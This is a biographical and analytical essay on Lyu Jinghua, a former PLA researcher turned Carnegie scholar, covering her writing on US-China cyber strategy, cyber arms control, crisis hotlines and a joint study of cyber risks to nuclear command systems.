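# Lyu Jinghua: From the PLA Academy of Military Science to the Carnegie Endowment

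## Studying the United States for the Chinese military, to early 2018

Lyu Jinghua (吕晶华) is a retired colonel of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, who writes on cyber conflict and US-China military relations. She spent the last ten years of her service in Beijing explaining the United States to Chinese readers. In 2018 she moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where she explained China to Americans. Her path is unusual both for this reversal and because it took a former PLA officer into the policy world of the PLA's main rival.

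Her surname also appears in English as Lu, the spelling that American analysts used while she was in uniform.

### The Academy and its centre on the United States

Lyu worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's central institute for research on strategy and doctrine. The PLA founded it in Beijing in March 1958, and by 2002 it had about 500 researchers, more than any other research body in the Chinese military. Much of their work is closer to staff work than to scholarship. According to *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler 2014), they write reports for the General Staff and the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. They also draft speeches for senior commanders, and some sit on the small groups that write major documents such as the defence white paper.

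The Academy also produces editions of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a book that senior officers use for teaching and reference. The PLA's National Defense University publishes a rival version. *The Latest Indication of the PLA's Network Warfare Strategy* (Kania, 2015) suggests that the Academy's 2013 edition may carry more authority than the university's 2015 one, because the Academy is more directly involved in forming strategy. On cyber conflict, Lyu's specialty, the 2013 edition puts defence first, on the grounds that China was at a disadvantage against its "primary strategic adversary", which Kania takes to mean the United States. It also acknowledges "very large differences" of opinion about cyber deterrence, the idea that the threat of a cyber attack can dissuade an opponent.

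Lyu's own unit was the Center on China-America Defense Relations. The activities of Major General Yao Yunzhu, its director in the years when Lyu was publishing, show part of its purpose. Peking University's profile *YAO Yunzhu* (2025) lists her as the centre's director emeritus. Yao spoke several times at the deterrence symposium that US Strategic Command holds in Omaha, and Wheeler counts her as a frequent and especially knowledgeable participant in unofficial talks on nuclear weapons. In 2013 she questioned the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, in open session at a conference in Singapore. In June of that year Beijing Review (2013) carried an article by the centre's director that called for specialised working groups and more frequent meetings between the two militaries. Exchanges had involved medical teams, army bands and port calls, and the director wanted to add training, logistics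 and joint exercises. Part of the centre's job was therefore to meet Americans and argue for steadier contact, but Lyu's account of her own post concerns an internal task.

### What Lyu did there

Lyu described the job in a November 2020 interview with The Wire China, a magazine that covers China's economy and politics. She had to help people in China, "especially in the military", to understand what the United States was doing and "the logic for doing that". This meant she had to describe American policy, explain what had driven Washington to adopt it, and explain what it meant for China and the rest of the world. She described this as offering her compatriots a view of the United States "that they don't hear very often", which implies that she found the usual Chinese account of American motives too narrow.

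By the same account, she served for more than twenty years, the last ten as an analyst of the United States, and ended as a research fellow at the centre. *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order?* (Kania, 2016) supports part of this. In July 2016 it identified her as a postdoctoral researcher at the centre whose dissertation dealt with American strategic thinking on cyber warfare. The interview and biographical notes from places where she later worked or published are the sources for the rest of her career, including her length of service, her decade of work on the United States, her retirement in 2016, her final rank, her appearances at international forums and her next job. The notes are on the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's page *Lyu Jinghua*, on Lawfare's author page *Lyu Jinghua*, and from HD, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which she joined in 2021. They agree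 with one another, but this adds little evidence because people usually supply such notes themselves.

One small discrepancy is that Kania gave Lyu's rank in mid-2016 as lieutenant colonel, one step below colonel. Either Lyu was promoted shortly before she left, or Kania took the rank from the byline of an older article.

### Forums and unofficial talks

Lyu attended the Seoul Defense Dialogue, the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, and the Xiangshan Forum, China's own defence conference in Beijing, as a PLA delegate. The Shangri-La Dialogue is the best known of the three. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, has held it every year since 2002 for defence ministers, officers, academics and journalists. Speakers talk on the record and take questions from the floor.

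The Academy regularly sends people to the Shangri-La Dialogue. According to Global Times (2025), deputy chiefs of the general staff led the Chinese delegation in most years between 2007 and 2016, but vice presidents of the Academy led it in 2012, 2017 and 2018. The Academy still sends researchers. *Chinese military delegation attends Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore* (Jiang, 2026) lists Academy scholars in a delegation led by a professor from the National Defense University. A researcher like Lyu therefore helped represent the PLA to foreigners, even though her main readers were in China.

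Scholars and former officials of different countries also meet more quietly than at these public conferences, in track-two dialogues, where they discuss a dispute without negotiating for their governments. The name dates from a 1981 article in the journal *Foreign Policy* by Joseph Montville, an American diplomat working on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and William Davidson, who headed an institute for psychiatry and foreign affairs. They started from the social psychologist Herbert Kelman's claim that clashes of interest and ideology cause most international conflicts, but psychological barriers help to keep them going, because each side stops noticing that the other might change. Formal diplomacy ("track one") is badly suited to removing such barriers, and Montville and Davidson thought that unofficial, less structured conversation might do better.

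Practitioners have since added an intermediate category, track 1.5, for meetings in which serving officials or officers take part in an unofficial capacity, though Wheeler notes that nobody applies the distinction strictly. Both kinds of talks usually take place in private, under a rule that lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. They have multiplied in Asia since the Cold War. A survey for 2008 found 269 track-two processes in the Asia-Pacific, on subjects from disaster relief to security.

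Wheeler looked at the nuclear talks with China, including a series in Beijing and Hawaii that a Pentagon agency had funded since 2004, and concluded that they had achieved modest results. American participants found that the Chinese were skilled at avoiding questions they did not want to answer and reluctant to send their best-informed strategists. Ideas from one round often got no follow-up in the next, and the Americans learned about Chinese nuclear policy slowly, over many meetings. But the two countries produced a shared glossary of nuclear terms, and each could tell the other what worried it. Contacts also continued when official channels froze, as military ones between Washington and Beijing repeatedly did.

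The same study gives reason to read PLA delegates' remarks abroad with care. Chinese participants told their American counterparts that they held coordination sessions before the meetings, and Wheeler treats official approval of prepared remarks as normal practice. Lyu's remarks in uniform are therefore poor evidence of her own views. Her signed articles are better evidence, though she also wrote them as a serving officer.

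### Writing on cyber conflict in Chinese

Carnegie lists *China Military Science*, *International Review*, *Military Art Journal* and the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, as outlets for her work. Kania's notes confirm the first and provide titles. In 2014 the Military Science Press published Lyu's book 《美国网络空间战思想研究》 (*Research on U.S. Strategic Thinking on Cyber Warfare*), which is on the same subject as her dissertation and probably grew out of it. That year *China Military Science*, the Academy's official journal, published her study of international arms control in cyberspace. In September 2015 *China Information Security* published her article on where China and the United States differed over cyber arms control and where they might cooperate.

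A short commentary from May 2015, very likely by Lyu, gives an idea of her daily work. The Pentagon had just published a new cyber strategy, and a spokesman for China's defence ministry had condemned it for "groundless accusations" and warned of an arms race. Segal's *A Chinese Response to the Department of Defense's New Cyber Strategy* summarised a different sort of reply, by a "Lu Jinghua" of the Academy. Segal calls the author "he", but the name, employer and subject all fit Lyu.

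In the commentary, the author reduced the American strategy to deterrence, offence and alliances, and questioned whether each would work. Deterrence requires the victim to know whom to punish, but attacks can come from states or private groups, and the author doubted that Washington could reliably tell which. On offence, the author assumed that attackers in cyberspace will always get through, so a defender must rely on retaliation. The strategy left the timing of retaliation open, although a response long after an attack may deter nobody. It was also unclear what law would cover American offensive operations, since states had agreed on no code of conduct.

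Segal noticed that the author gave alliances more weight than analysts outside China did, especially the revised defence guidelines between the United States and Japan. The author doubted that the allies trusted each other enough, because Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance had damaged relations with France and Germany, and allies who plan network operations together must share very sensitive information. Many websites in China reprinted the piece. It is recognisably the work of someone whose job was to take an American document seriously on its own terms, and an American critic could have raised most of the same questions.

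The articles on arms control are more ambitious because Lyu proposed something in them. They appeared at a bad time for the subject. The United States had indicted PLA hackers in May 2014, and the two governments' working group on cyber security had stopped meeting. The mood had improved a little by September 2015, when Xi Jinping and Barack Obama pledged to refrain from cyber attacks on each other's civilian critical infrastructure in peacetime.

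According to Kania, whose summary is the source for what follows, Lyu saw three disagreements. The first was over law. Washington wanted to apply existing rules, including the laws of armed conflict, to cyberspace, whereas Beijing wanted a new treaty. The second looks like a quarrel over words but goes deeper. Americans spoke of "cyber security", and Chinese officials of "information security", a term that implies much wider control over information itself. The third concerned how much to forbid. China argued for a complete ban on cyber weapons and the United States for a partial one. (Kania adds, on her own account, that Beijing was probably building such weapons while it argued for the ban.)

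Lyu did not think these differences would go away soon, and her proposals work around them. She wanted the two sides to first agree on basic terms, such as what a "cyber weapon" is, then set up a joint mechanism to remove the obstacles to verification, and aim for a norm on the *use* of cyber weapons, since nobody can stop their spread. The last proposal matters most because classical arms control limits possession, which inspectors check by counting weapons such as missiles. Software can be copied easily and hidden on any machine, so inspectors would have little to count. A rule about use covers attacks, which victims at least sometimes notice. Lyu thought that rules for military cyber operations could come first and wider cooperation could follow.

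Enforcing a norm on use requires establishing who broke it. Kania warns that the PLA's plans to mobilise civilians could make this harder in a crisis, because they would allow plausible deniability. For a ban on cyber operations against certain critical infrastructure, such as civilian nuclear facilities, she suggests investigating violations and having an independent international panel of experts approve countermeasures. If Lyu wrote the May 2015 commentary, she had argued a few months earlier that the United States could not reliably establish who was responsible. Her call for a verification mechanism may have been an attempt to address this problem, but it does little more than identify it.

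Lyu differed from many colleagues on the Tallinn Manual, a study of how existing international law applies to cyber operations. A NATO-accredited centre in Estonia had convened the legal experts who wrote it. PLA writers had read the manual as a sign of hostile intent, but Lyu treated it as something to build on. She pointed out that it recognises a form of sovereignty in cyberspace, which was Beijing's central demand.

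Kania accordingly places her among the "institutionalists" in the PLA, who saw some value in common rules, and contrasts them with "realists". Hao Yeli, a general who had been deputy head of a General Staff department, called cyber rule-making "a chess game of interests" among great powers. Ye Zheng, a major general at Lyu's own Academy, accused the United States of a double standard and urged China to promote norms that served its sovereignty. But the camps were closer than these labels suggest, since Ye also thought states might one day reach cyber agreements like those on nuclear arms.

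Lyu's view probably carried little weight at the time. Kania describes her as a relatively junior scholar, one of the PLA's "emerging experts on cyber conflict", whose position was probably not the mainstream one. Her view also conflicted with doctrine. The Academy's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* describes cyber struggle as constant in peace and war, and anticipates attacks on power, transport and communications systems. It also calls for civilians and soldiers to fight together in ways that make the two hard to tell apart. Serious limits on military cyber operations would have required the PLA to give up part of what Lyu's own institute was teaching its senior officers.

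An argument for restraint can also come from self-interest rather than dovishness. Kania points out that China was increasingly aware of its own vulnerability and of American superiority in offensive cyber operations, and a weaker side has good reasons to want limits. Still, the Academy's official journal published a case for cyber arms control by one of the Academy's own officers, which is some evidence that the question was open inside the PLA.

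### Retirement and the Pangoal Institution

Lyu left the PLA in 2016 and, as she told The Wire China, began to think about "a very different type of career". She spent more than a year as a senior fellow at the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank for public policy and social science. Her own account and Lawfare's both place this post after her retirement, though HD's note could be read to mean that she held it while still serving.

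Leaving the military changed her standing in unofficial diplomacy. A serving officer's participation makes a track-two meeting track 1.5, while retired officers are among the people for whom Montville and Davidson devised track two. In 2018 she joined Carnegie's Cyber Policy Initiative as a visiting scholar to work on cyber stability between China and the United States.

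## Essays and interviews at the Carnegie Endowment, 2018 to 2020

Lyu told The Wire China that her work at Carnegie, the reverse of her old job, was "giving the Western audience a voice from China". Some people in Washington at first saw her only as a retired officer and were suspicious of her, but she said this eased once they knew her. She wrote mostly short pieces for policy readers. Like much of her work in Beijing, the first important one was about a Pentagon document.

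### From "active cyber defense" to "defend forward"

In September 2018 the Pentagon released a summary of its new cyber strategy, the third after those of 2011 and 2015. A month later Lyu (2018) compared all three in *A Chinese Perspective on the Pentagon's Cyber Strategy*, published on the American national security site Lawfare. She thought the biggest change was in the operating concept, which is what commanders intend to do and with what resources. In 2011 the Pentagon's concept was "active cyber defense", which meant detecting and stopping intrusions in real time, before they could affect the department's networks. The Pentagon dropped the phrase from the 2015 strategy, though officials kept using it. In 2018 the Pentagon introduced "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile activity "at its source", even when that activity falls below the level of armed conflict.

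Lyu considered this more proactive and potentially more escalatory. American forces would now work outside their own networks. Paul Nakasone, who ran both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, had spoken that August of "getting into our adversary's networks". American forces would probably also protect more than military systems, because they rely on commercial transport and an enemy could delay them by attacking a commercial harbour's computers. The text published by the Department of Defense (2018) supports her on both points. The department wanted to stop threats "before they reach their targets" and to help protect defence contractors' networks.

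She then compared the threats the Pentagon had named. In 2011 it wrote about states, small groups, insiders and weak supply chains. In 2015 it named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, in that order, along with terrorists and criminals. In 2018 China came first, followed by Russia, North Korea and Iran, and Lyu found no non-state group among the threats. She did not think the new order was accidental. Among the same four countries, China had moved from fourth in the National Military Strategy of June 2015 to second in a Pentagon statement of February 2016 and first in the National Defense Strategy of 2018. She wrote that after the tariffs of March 2018, even a change this small signaled to Beijing that Washington saw it as a potential adversary. The Pentagon also wrote openly of "long-term strategic competition with China and Russia".

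American capabilities had also grown. Cyber Command had become a full combatant command in 2018, and all 133 of its mission teams were fully operational by May of that year, four months ahead of schedule. Lyu cited a report co-written by Yao Yunzhu, the former director of her centre in Beijing, for the view that the United States already had a large military advantage in cyberspace. She rejected the idea that the new American posture was a response to China's.

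### Retaliation and pre-emption

The Chinese military also uses the term "active defence", but as a guideline for its strategy as a whole. Drawing on China's 2015 defence white paper, Lyu described this as being defensive in strategy but offensive in operations and tactics, and striking only after an opponent has attacked. She therefore saw the main difference between the two countries as China's preference for retaliation and the United States' preference for pre-emption. As evidence, she quoted the Pentagon's statement that it "seeks to preempt, defeat, or deter malicious cyber activity".

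The contrast is less clear than this. Lyu's quotation leaves out the end of the Pentagon's sentence, which limits it to activity against American critical infrastructure that could cause a "significant cyber incident". Her general reading still holds, because defend forward also covers much less serious activity. She acknowledged that Beijing had published no detailed account of how active defence would work in cyberspace. This is a serious gap, because a promise to strike second means little until others know what counts as the first strike, which in cyberspace could be a stolen file, dormant code in a power grid or a blackout.

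American officials had their own reason for doubt. According to Magzter's *China Broadens Cyber Options*, the Pentagon told Congress in May 2019 that the PLA had consistently advocated cyber attacks on an enemy's command and logistics networks early in a conflict. A military can plan such attacks and intend to use them only in retaliation, but an opponent who discovers the plans cannot tell whether that is the intention.

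Lyu wrote that China did not seek an arms race and was developing its cyber forces to keep up with military technology and be able to win a local war. American planners could say much the same of themselves, which is how a security dilemma arises. One state's steps to protect itself make others feel threatened, they respond in kind, and the first state ends up less secure. She predicted that the new strategy would have this effect, because the strongest cyber power was building more forces and adopting a more offensive posture. She thought the danger was greater in cyberspace, where operations are more likely to cause an unintended crisis.

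Lyu found it alarming that phrases about mitigating risk and controlling escalation, present in the two earlier strategies, had disappeared. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Pentagon had published only a seven-page summary in 2018, and in it still promised to develop confidence-building measures, such as notifications and hotlines, that lower the risk of misreading. Lyu did not mention this promise. She also disliked the Pentagon's call for a "more lethal" force, and in the United States, The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's Cyber Strategy* also questioned whether lethality was a central idea for cyberspace.

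### Self-restraint and the 2015 agreement

Lyu proposed self-restraint instead. She argued that if one power held back, others might do the same, and that mutual restraint could lead to non-binding agreements and eventually to treaties. Existing proposals offered a starting point. A United Nations group of governmental experts had recommended that states not attack critical infrastructure or computer emergency response teams. Microsoft had proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention", and Lyu's programme at Carnegie had called on states to protect the integrity of financial data.

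Lyu expected American readers to object that restraint had not stopped Russia's alleged interference in the 2016 election. She answered by citing the September 2015 agreement between Xi Jinping and Barack Obama, in which each government promised not to hack for trade secrets to benefit its own companies. She cited James Lewis, an American specialist in Washington, for the view that the agreement had made relations more stable. She also cited reports of a notable decline in commercial espionage attributed to Chinese sources, "at least in the first few months".

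That record covers only a few months of an agreement that was by then three years old. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy describes China as "persistently exfiltrating sensitive information" from American public and private institutions. But the Pentagon is an interested party, and the agreement forbade theft for companies but not spying for the state, a distinction the accusation doesn't make. The first months look encouraging, but neither source establishes what happened afterwards.

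Even full compliance with the promise on trade secrets would have supported Lyu's argument less than she suggested, because the promise concerned theft and her essay was about military operations. The promise also followed the American indictment of PLA hackers in 2014, so a reader could as easily conclude that pressure works.

The American argument against Lyu's position was that restraint had already failed. In a fact sheet on the strategy, the Department of Defense argued that countries too weak to confront American military power directly were using cyber operations against the United States every day. On this view, the United States was losing secrets and influence while it held back, and further restraint would prolong the losses. Lyu had anticipated this argument, writing that restraint was "still less risky than being dragged into an unintended cyber conflict". They disagreed about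 how to weigh steady, visible losses against a small chance of disaster, and neither Lyu nor the Pentagon tried to estimate that chance.

American strategy in 2026 is even more offensive. In March, the White House (2026) promised to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks". In August, it let private firms join government-directed operations against transnational groups, according to *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026). *Going on the Offensive* (Tan, 2026) describes more governments expanding their offensive capabilities and lowering the threshold for using them.

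This looks like what Lyu predicted, but Tan links it to growing attacks by states and criminals and does not blame the American posture. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, argues that China has built a hacking apparatus to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in war, while the United States lacks a credible deterrent. A security dilemma would produce much the same build-up as a response to one aggressive state, so the build-up alone cannot show which explanation is right.

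### Hotlines, and a measure of Chinese power

In January 2019 Lyu turned to practical steps in *Keeping China–U.S. Cyber Conflict Off the Cards* (Lyu, 2019), written for East Asia Forum, a site on Asian policy. She pointed out that the two governments had channels for cybercrime and law enforcement, and that their emergency response teams cooperated, but that their militaries took part in none of this. The two defence ministries already had a telephone link, which their navies had once used to discuss tensions in the South China Sea. She wanted the two sides to use it in cyber crises too.

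She also wanted to extend an existing memorandum, under which the two sides notify each other of major military activities, to cyberspace. They could explain their strategies and doctrines to each other and observe each other's exercises. Think tanks could begin with tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. The telephone link would be the easiest of these to arrange. Observing exercises would probably be the hardest, because a cyber weapon, unlike a missile, may become useless once the other side has seen it and knows which flaw to repair.

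In the article, Lyu also suggested discussing rules against attacks on critical infrastructure, and rules on self-destruct mechanisms that would contain the damage after a cyber weapon's use. She thought some escalatory operations might need to be banned, and gave two examples: Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear facilities, and "Left of Launch", an effort to stop North Korean missiles from taking off. Both are usually attributed to the United States, Stuxnet jointly with Israel, and she gave no example of a Chinese operation.

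In an April article for the International Peace Institute's Global Observatory, *What Are China's Cyber Capabilities and Intentions?*, Lyu (2019) argued that China had developed its cyber forces in response to others, above all the United States. The American victory in the Gulf War had led the PLA in 1993 to prepare for high-technology wars, and in 2004, after the invasion of Iraq, it made information technology the centre of its planning. Lyu also acknowledged a domestic aim, writing that the Chinese government monitors social media because it fears the kind of unrest that social media helped to organise in Iran in 2009, in the Arab Spring and in the London riots of 2011.

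She asked readers to distinguish destructive cyber attacks from spying, spying for national security from spying for profit, and attacks a government has ordered from attacks investigators have only traced to its territory. She wrote that there was "no irrefutable evidence" that China had taken part in destructive attacks. The distinctions are useful, but hardly any attribution of a cyber attack is irrefutable, and many American complaints were about theft.

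Her doubts about tracing attackers also weaken the article's case for investing in defence. Citing the PLA senior colonel Li Daguang, she argued that a well-defended victim can answer the first attack with a precise counter-attack, but the victim can do this only if it knows who was responsible.

Lyu also thought that foreigners overrated Chinese power. She proposed judging it by research, industry, infrastructure, diplomacy and cultural reach as well as military strength, and by that measure China was far behind. It came 80th of 176 countries in a 2017 index of information technology, only 1.7 per cent of websites used Chinese, and Chinese industry depended on eight American companies, including Apple and Qualcomm. But figures on a country's economy and internet use are weak evidence of how well its military can break into a network. North Korea's websites were not the reason the Pentagon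 named it as a cyber threat in both 2015 and 2018.

### The two militaries in 2020

Lyu returned to the risk of accidents during the pandemic. In *U.S., China Should Pursue Peace, Not Military Brinkmanship*, published in May 2020 by Defense One, an American site on military affairs, Lyu (2020) warned that China and the United States could stumble into war. Both militaries were operating more intensively. The PLA claimed to have expelled the American destroyer Barry from waters near the Paracel Islands in the South China Sea, and the US Navy then sent a second ship. Meanwhile, cancelled exercises and quarantines were reducing training and maintenance, which made collisions more likely. Mistrust was also growing, with 66 per cent of Americans holding a negative view of China, up from 47 per cent in 2018. Lyu criticised leaders in both countries for spreading conspiracy stories about the virus.

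Lyu asked for a better hotline, agreed principles for managing a crisis and clearer red lines. She also suggested that the two militaries could help countries in South and Southeast Asia fight the virus. She admitted that some readers might find these ideas "far-fetched". Washington had a more basic objection, since it accused China of "exploiting the distraction or vulnerability of other states" to press unlawful claims at sea. If so, a hotline would do little about the danger, which came from China's own actions. Lyu quoted the charge and Beijing's reply without saying which was right. When Tsinghua University in Beijing reposted the article, it listed her as an adjunct fellow of its security centre as well as a Carnegie scholar.

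The Wire China interviewed Lyu in November 2020, when she was 43 and back in Beijing. She said Americans' biggest misperception about the PLA was that it was aggressive. China had 14 neighbours by land and its military had an enormous task, so a defensive strategy gave it the best chance of success. She had also concluded from Iraq and Afghanistan that battlefield victories counted for little without a clear national objective. A war, she said, would destroy the peaceful conditions that China needed to develop its economy.

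The interviewer countered in brackets that Chinese and Indian troops had clashed in the Himalayas that summer and that Xi had kept military options open against Taiwan. Lyu herself said that China would "have to react" to any action that made its government feel peaceful reunification was in danger. Such an action could be purely political. If force in response still counts as defence, then "defensive" describes how China sees its claims, and Americans cannot take it to mean that China would never fire first.

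She called the Taiwan Strait the riskiest area but wanted more attention given to the South China Sea, where almost all the disputes between the two militaries came together. China believed that the United States wanted to confine it within the first island chain, which runs roughly from Japan to Borneo, and Americans feared that China would push them out. She said China could accept American alliances but not their use to suppress it. She thought China could also tolerate some of the US Navy's freedom-of-navigation operations, but not those that challenged its sovereignty. The United States conducts such operations to contest claims it considers unlawful, so her distinction does not resolve the main dispute.

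Lyu was more positive about military contacts. She said they had lagged behind political relations in the 1990s but were now ahead, because both sides feared that a misunderstanding could start a war. The two militaries had hotlines and two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major activities and one on encounters at sea and in the air. Lyu thought this was not enough, and wanted hotlines that worked round the clock in a crisis, more room for track-two dialogues, and a return to the official dialogues, most of which the militaries no longer held as planned. The lapse in official dialogues is hard to reconcile with her claim that the militaries were "collaborating very well".

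### TikTok, technology and ideology

In August 2020 President Donald Trump issued orders against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. Carnegie asked Lyu and Jon Bateman, a colleague who had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, the same questions about the orders, and they answered separately in *What Is the U.S. Ban on TikTok and WeChat All About?* (Bateman and Lyu 2020). Lyu expected the bans to hurt Chinese companies first, which would lose markets and components, but she thought American companies would suffer too. In one survey, Chinese phone users preferred keeping WeChat to keeping an iPhone by 20 to one. In the long run, she expected the bans to push China towards self-sufficiency and isolation, and Trump's plan for a "clean network" without China to split the internet.

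She argued more generally that governments should stop treating every cyber problem as a matter of national security. She reserved the term for critical infrastructure, data vital to the state, and matters such as cyber terrorism, arms proliferation and military strength. For other problems, she argued, detecting malware and recovering quickly was cheaper than trying to eliminate attacks. Beijing would have to change a good deal to follow this advice, because its concept of "information security" extends to the spread of ideas.

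Bateman shared some of her criticism. He thought Washington had no clear strategy, and that refusing all risk from Chinese technology would cause a severe economic split. But he did not accept that American policy alone was driving the two countries apart. He pointed out that China had long restricted American technology companies through the Great Firewall, its system of internet censorship and controls, and that its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, openly aimed at self-sufficiency. He also found international agreements on cyber restraint "vague and underenforced", so he thought deterrence was necessary. This is the most direct American answer to her 2018 essay.

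Courts soon blocked the bans. According to the Quincy Institute, two courts ruled that the emergency law Trump had relied on did not let him ban TikTok, and another stopped the WeChat order on free-speech grounds. That September, in *Navigating the U.S.-China Competition in Cyberspace*, Lyu and Kalwani (2020) described the rivalry over 5G mobile networks as another badly managed dispute.

In the November interview, Lyu described how people in China had reacted. Many thought security was an excuse, some saw it as an election stunt, and others suspected that the US government was protecting Facebook from a competitor. The angriest compared a possible deal between TikTok and the American company Oracle to the treaty foreign powers imposed on China in 1901.

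Lyu considered tension over technology inevitable, whoever was president, because the gap between the United States and China was shrinking and technology would decide their future strength. Americans thought China would catch up very soon, but people in China still felt behind. In 2020 she thought China was "doing great at 5G and artificial intelligence", e-commerce and social media, but lagging in most other high technology, buying almost all its chips abroad and depending on foreign operating systems. She mentioned artificial intelligence only in this list and gave no evidence for the judgement. She added that American limits on Chinese students would hurt China at first, but would help it if one or two generations of its best scientists stayed at home.

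Lyu worried most about ideology in Washington. Some Americans argued that China could never be peaceful or friendly under Communist rule, and since its political system was not up for debate, this argument left nothing to negotiate. She also told her Chinese colleagues to stop explaining policy by what "Americans" want, because different groups of Americans want different things.

Yet in the same interview she said that China's own first concern about online information was ideology, specifically that the flow of information should not endanger social stability. Bateman had made a related objection in August, that the clash between this idea of security and the narrower one in liberal democracies had held back cyber diplomacy for years. Lyu did not expect a change of president to end the rivalry. She said that policy under Joe Biden, Trump's challenger in that year's election, might even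 be harder on China but would be more predictable, which would make Beijing more willing to negotiate.

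## The joint study of cyber threats to nuclear command, and her work since 2021

In April 2021 Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a Chinese think tank, published a study of what could happen if China or the United States hacked the systems that control the other's nuclear weapons. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) has seven authors, of whom Lyu is the third. Although she had been a PLA colonel, she was on Carnegie's team, with George Perkovich, who oversaw Carnegie's work on nuclear policy and technology, and Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official. The Chinese team consisted of Lu Chuanying and Xu Manshu of SIIS and two academics, Li Bin and Yang Fan. All seven signed the text without saying who wrote which parts, so none of it is safe evidence of Lyu's own opinions.

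### How the two teams worked

The project began in 2017, the year before Lyu joined Carnegie. Before starting, the teams made sure that both governments would welcome the research, though neither promised to endorse the results. By the end of 2019 the teams had held four working meetings in Washington and Beijing and two larger seminars in Shanghai and Beijing. They also met online more than ten times. They consulted experts including a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, two scholars from the PLA's National Defense University, and two researchers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons.

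The teams used only public sources, so officials could discuss the text without revealing secrets. It also meant the teams could explain how a disaster might happen, but not how secure either country's systems were.

They then translated the final English draft into Chinese and checked it word by word. The two editions match closely, apart from small differences in attribution. The English summary names Carnegie as the convener of the experts, while the summary of the Chinese edition, *关于中美建立网络-核指挥、控制与通信系统稳定性的报告* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), names both Carnegie and SIIS. The English text mentions allegations, "especially in the United States", that the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking was no longer working. The Chinese text attributes these to some American think tanks and security companies, which makes them sound less official.

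### NC3 and the reasons to hack it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system that connects a country's leaders to its nuclear weapons. It includes the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the command posts where leaders decide what to do, and the links that carry their orders to the forces. Perkovich and colleagues also counted supporting systems such as power supplies, because the rest cannot work without them.

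These systems are hard to protect, partly because very few people understand them as a whole. Engineers have modified them for decades, mixing old and new equipment, and the systems depend on other networks that may be less secure. The people who run them seldom talk to the people who conduct cyber operations, so a cyber operator may break into a foreign network without knowing that it has a nuclear role.

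States have strong reasons to try to break into another country's nuclear command systems. An intruder might learn that an attack is coming, or be reassured that none is. A country that discovers an intruder may lose confidence in its own weapons and become more cautious. In an extreme case, the intruder could stop the weapons from working. Spying and sabotage begin with the same kind of access (as one veteran operator put it, "when you are in, you are in"), so the victim cannot easily tell them apart.

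The authors thought the danger was especially great between China and the United States. Washington bases its nuclear policy towards Russia on mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither side could escape devastating retaliation, but has never accepted this as the basis of its relationship with China. The South China Morning Post, citing a 2020 Pentagon report, put the American arsenal at about 5,800 warheads and China's at about 200. Chinese planners therefore worry that the United States might try to destroy their weapons before they could use them.

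This imbalance could also make China careless. Chinese experts in the project considered their country much weaker in cyberspace, and assumed American officials knew that China had no intention of disabling American nuclear forces. If Chinese operators share this assumption, they may think spying on American NC3 carries little risk, even though American officials would treat it as a grave threat.

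### How spying could lead to a nuclear crisis

The study describes four types of dangerous situation:

- One country spies inside the core of the other's NC3.
- It spies on a dual-use system, which serves both conventional and nuclear forces, or on a supporting system such as a power supply.
- It attacks a dual-use or supporting system in order to hamper conventional forces, without intending any nuclear effect.
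- One country is so suspicious of the other, and so worried about its own weaknesses, that it mistakes a technical fault or human error for a cyber attack.

In the second type, a crisis could grow out of an operation that did no damage. Suppose American and Chinese ships are confronting each other at sea, and Washington wants to know whether China is about to fire conventional missiles. American operators break into a command network of the PLA Rocket Force. China may use the same network for its conventional and nuclear missiles, but the operators do not know this. Chinese technicians then find the intrusion and cannot tell whether it is meant to read messages or block them.

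Their superiors know about the reported American cyber operations against North Korean missiles and conclude that the Americans are preparing to strike China's nuclear forces. To avoid losing these forces, they might fit warheads to missiles, let local commanders decide when to launch, or prepare to fire as soon as they receive warning of an attack. When American intelligence notices, it looks to officials in Washington as if China is getting ready for nuclear war, and both sides come under pressure to strike first.

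Perkovich and colleagues discussed all these elements, though not as a single scenario. Each step is plausible, but they did not estimate how likely any of them was. The real incidents they cited support the scenario only partly. In the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, for example, Russian hackers planted false clues pointing to North Korea. The attack shows that hackers can mislead investigators, but it did not cause a nuclear alert.

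In a foreword, Carnegie's interim president, Thomas Carothers, called cyber operations especially prone to provoke escalation. But the authors wrote that cyber operations generally carry a lower risk of escalation than physical weapons, because they do less damage and the public may never hear of them. Both views can be right if nuclear systems are an exception. The danger would then be that operators who are used to getting away with ordinary hacking treat NC3 as just another target.

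### Oversight, and a pledge that divided the two sides

The authors' most practical proposal was that each government should control its own operators better, through five kinds of oversight for every cyber operation. Policy officials would consider how other countries and people at home might react if they discovered the operation. Technical reviewers would assess whether the tool would work as intended and whether someone could capture it and use it against its makers. Other reviews would check that the chain of command was clear, that exposure would not compromise too many intelligence sources, and that the operation was legal.

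A government could do all this alone and in secret, without trusting its rival. American experts feared that China's leaders did not closely supervise their operators, because Chinese military and intelligence bodies are compartmentalized. The United States had also moved towards looser control. According to the study, President Trump had reportedly made it easier in 2018 to approve offensive operations short of the use of force.

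Perkovich and Levite went further in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Defense One article that Lyu did not sign. They wanted independent "red teams", which look for flaws in a plan, to assess sensitive operations, because they thought it too dangerous to let the planners review their own work. They also wrote in their own voice about China's arms build-up and its intimidation of Taiwan, whereas the joint study had presented such complaints as American views.

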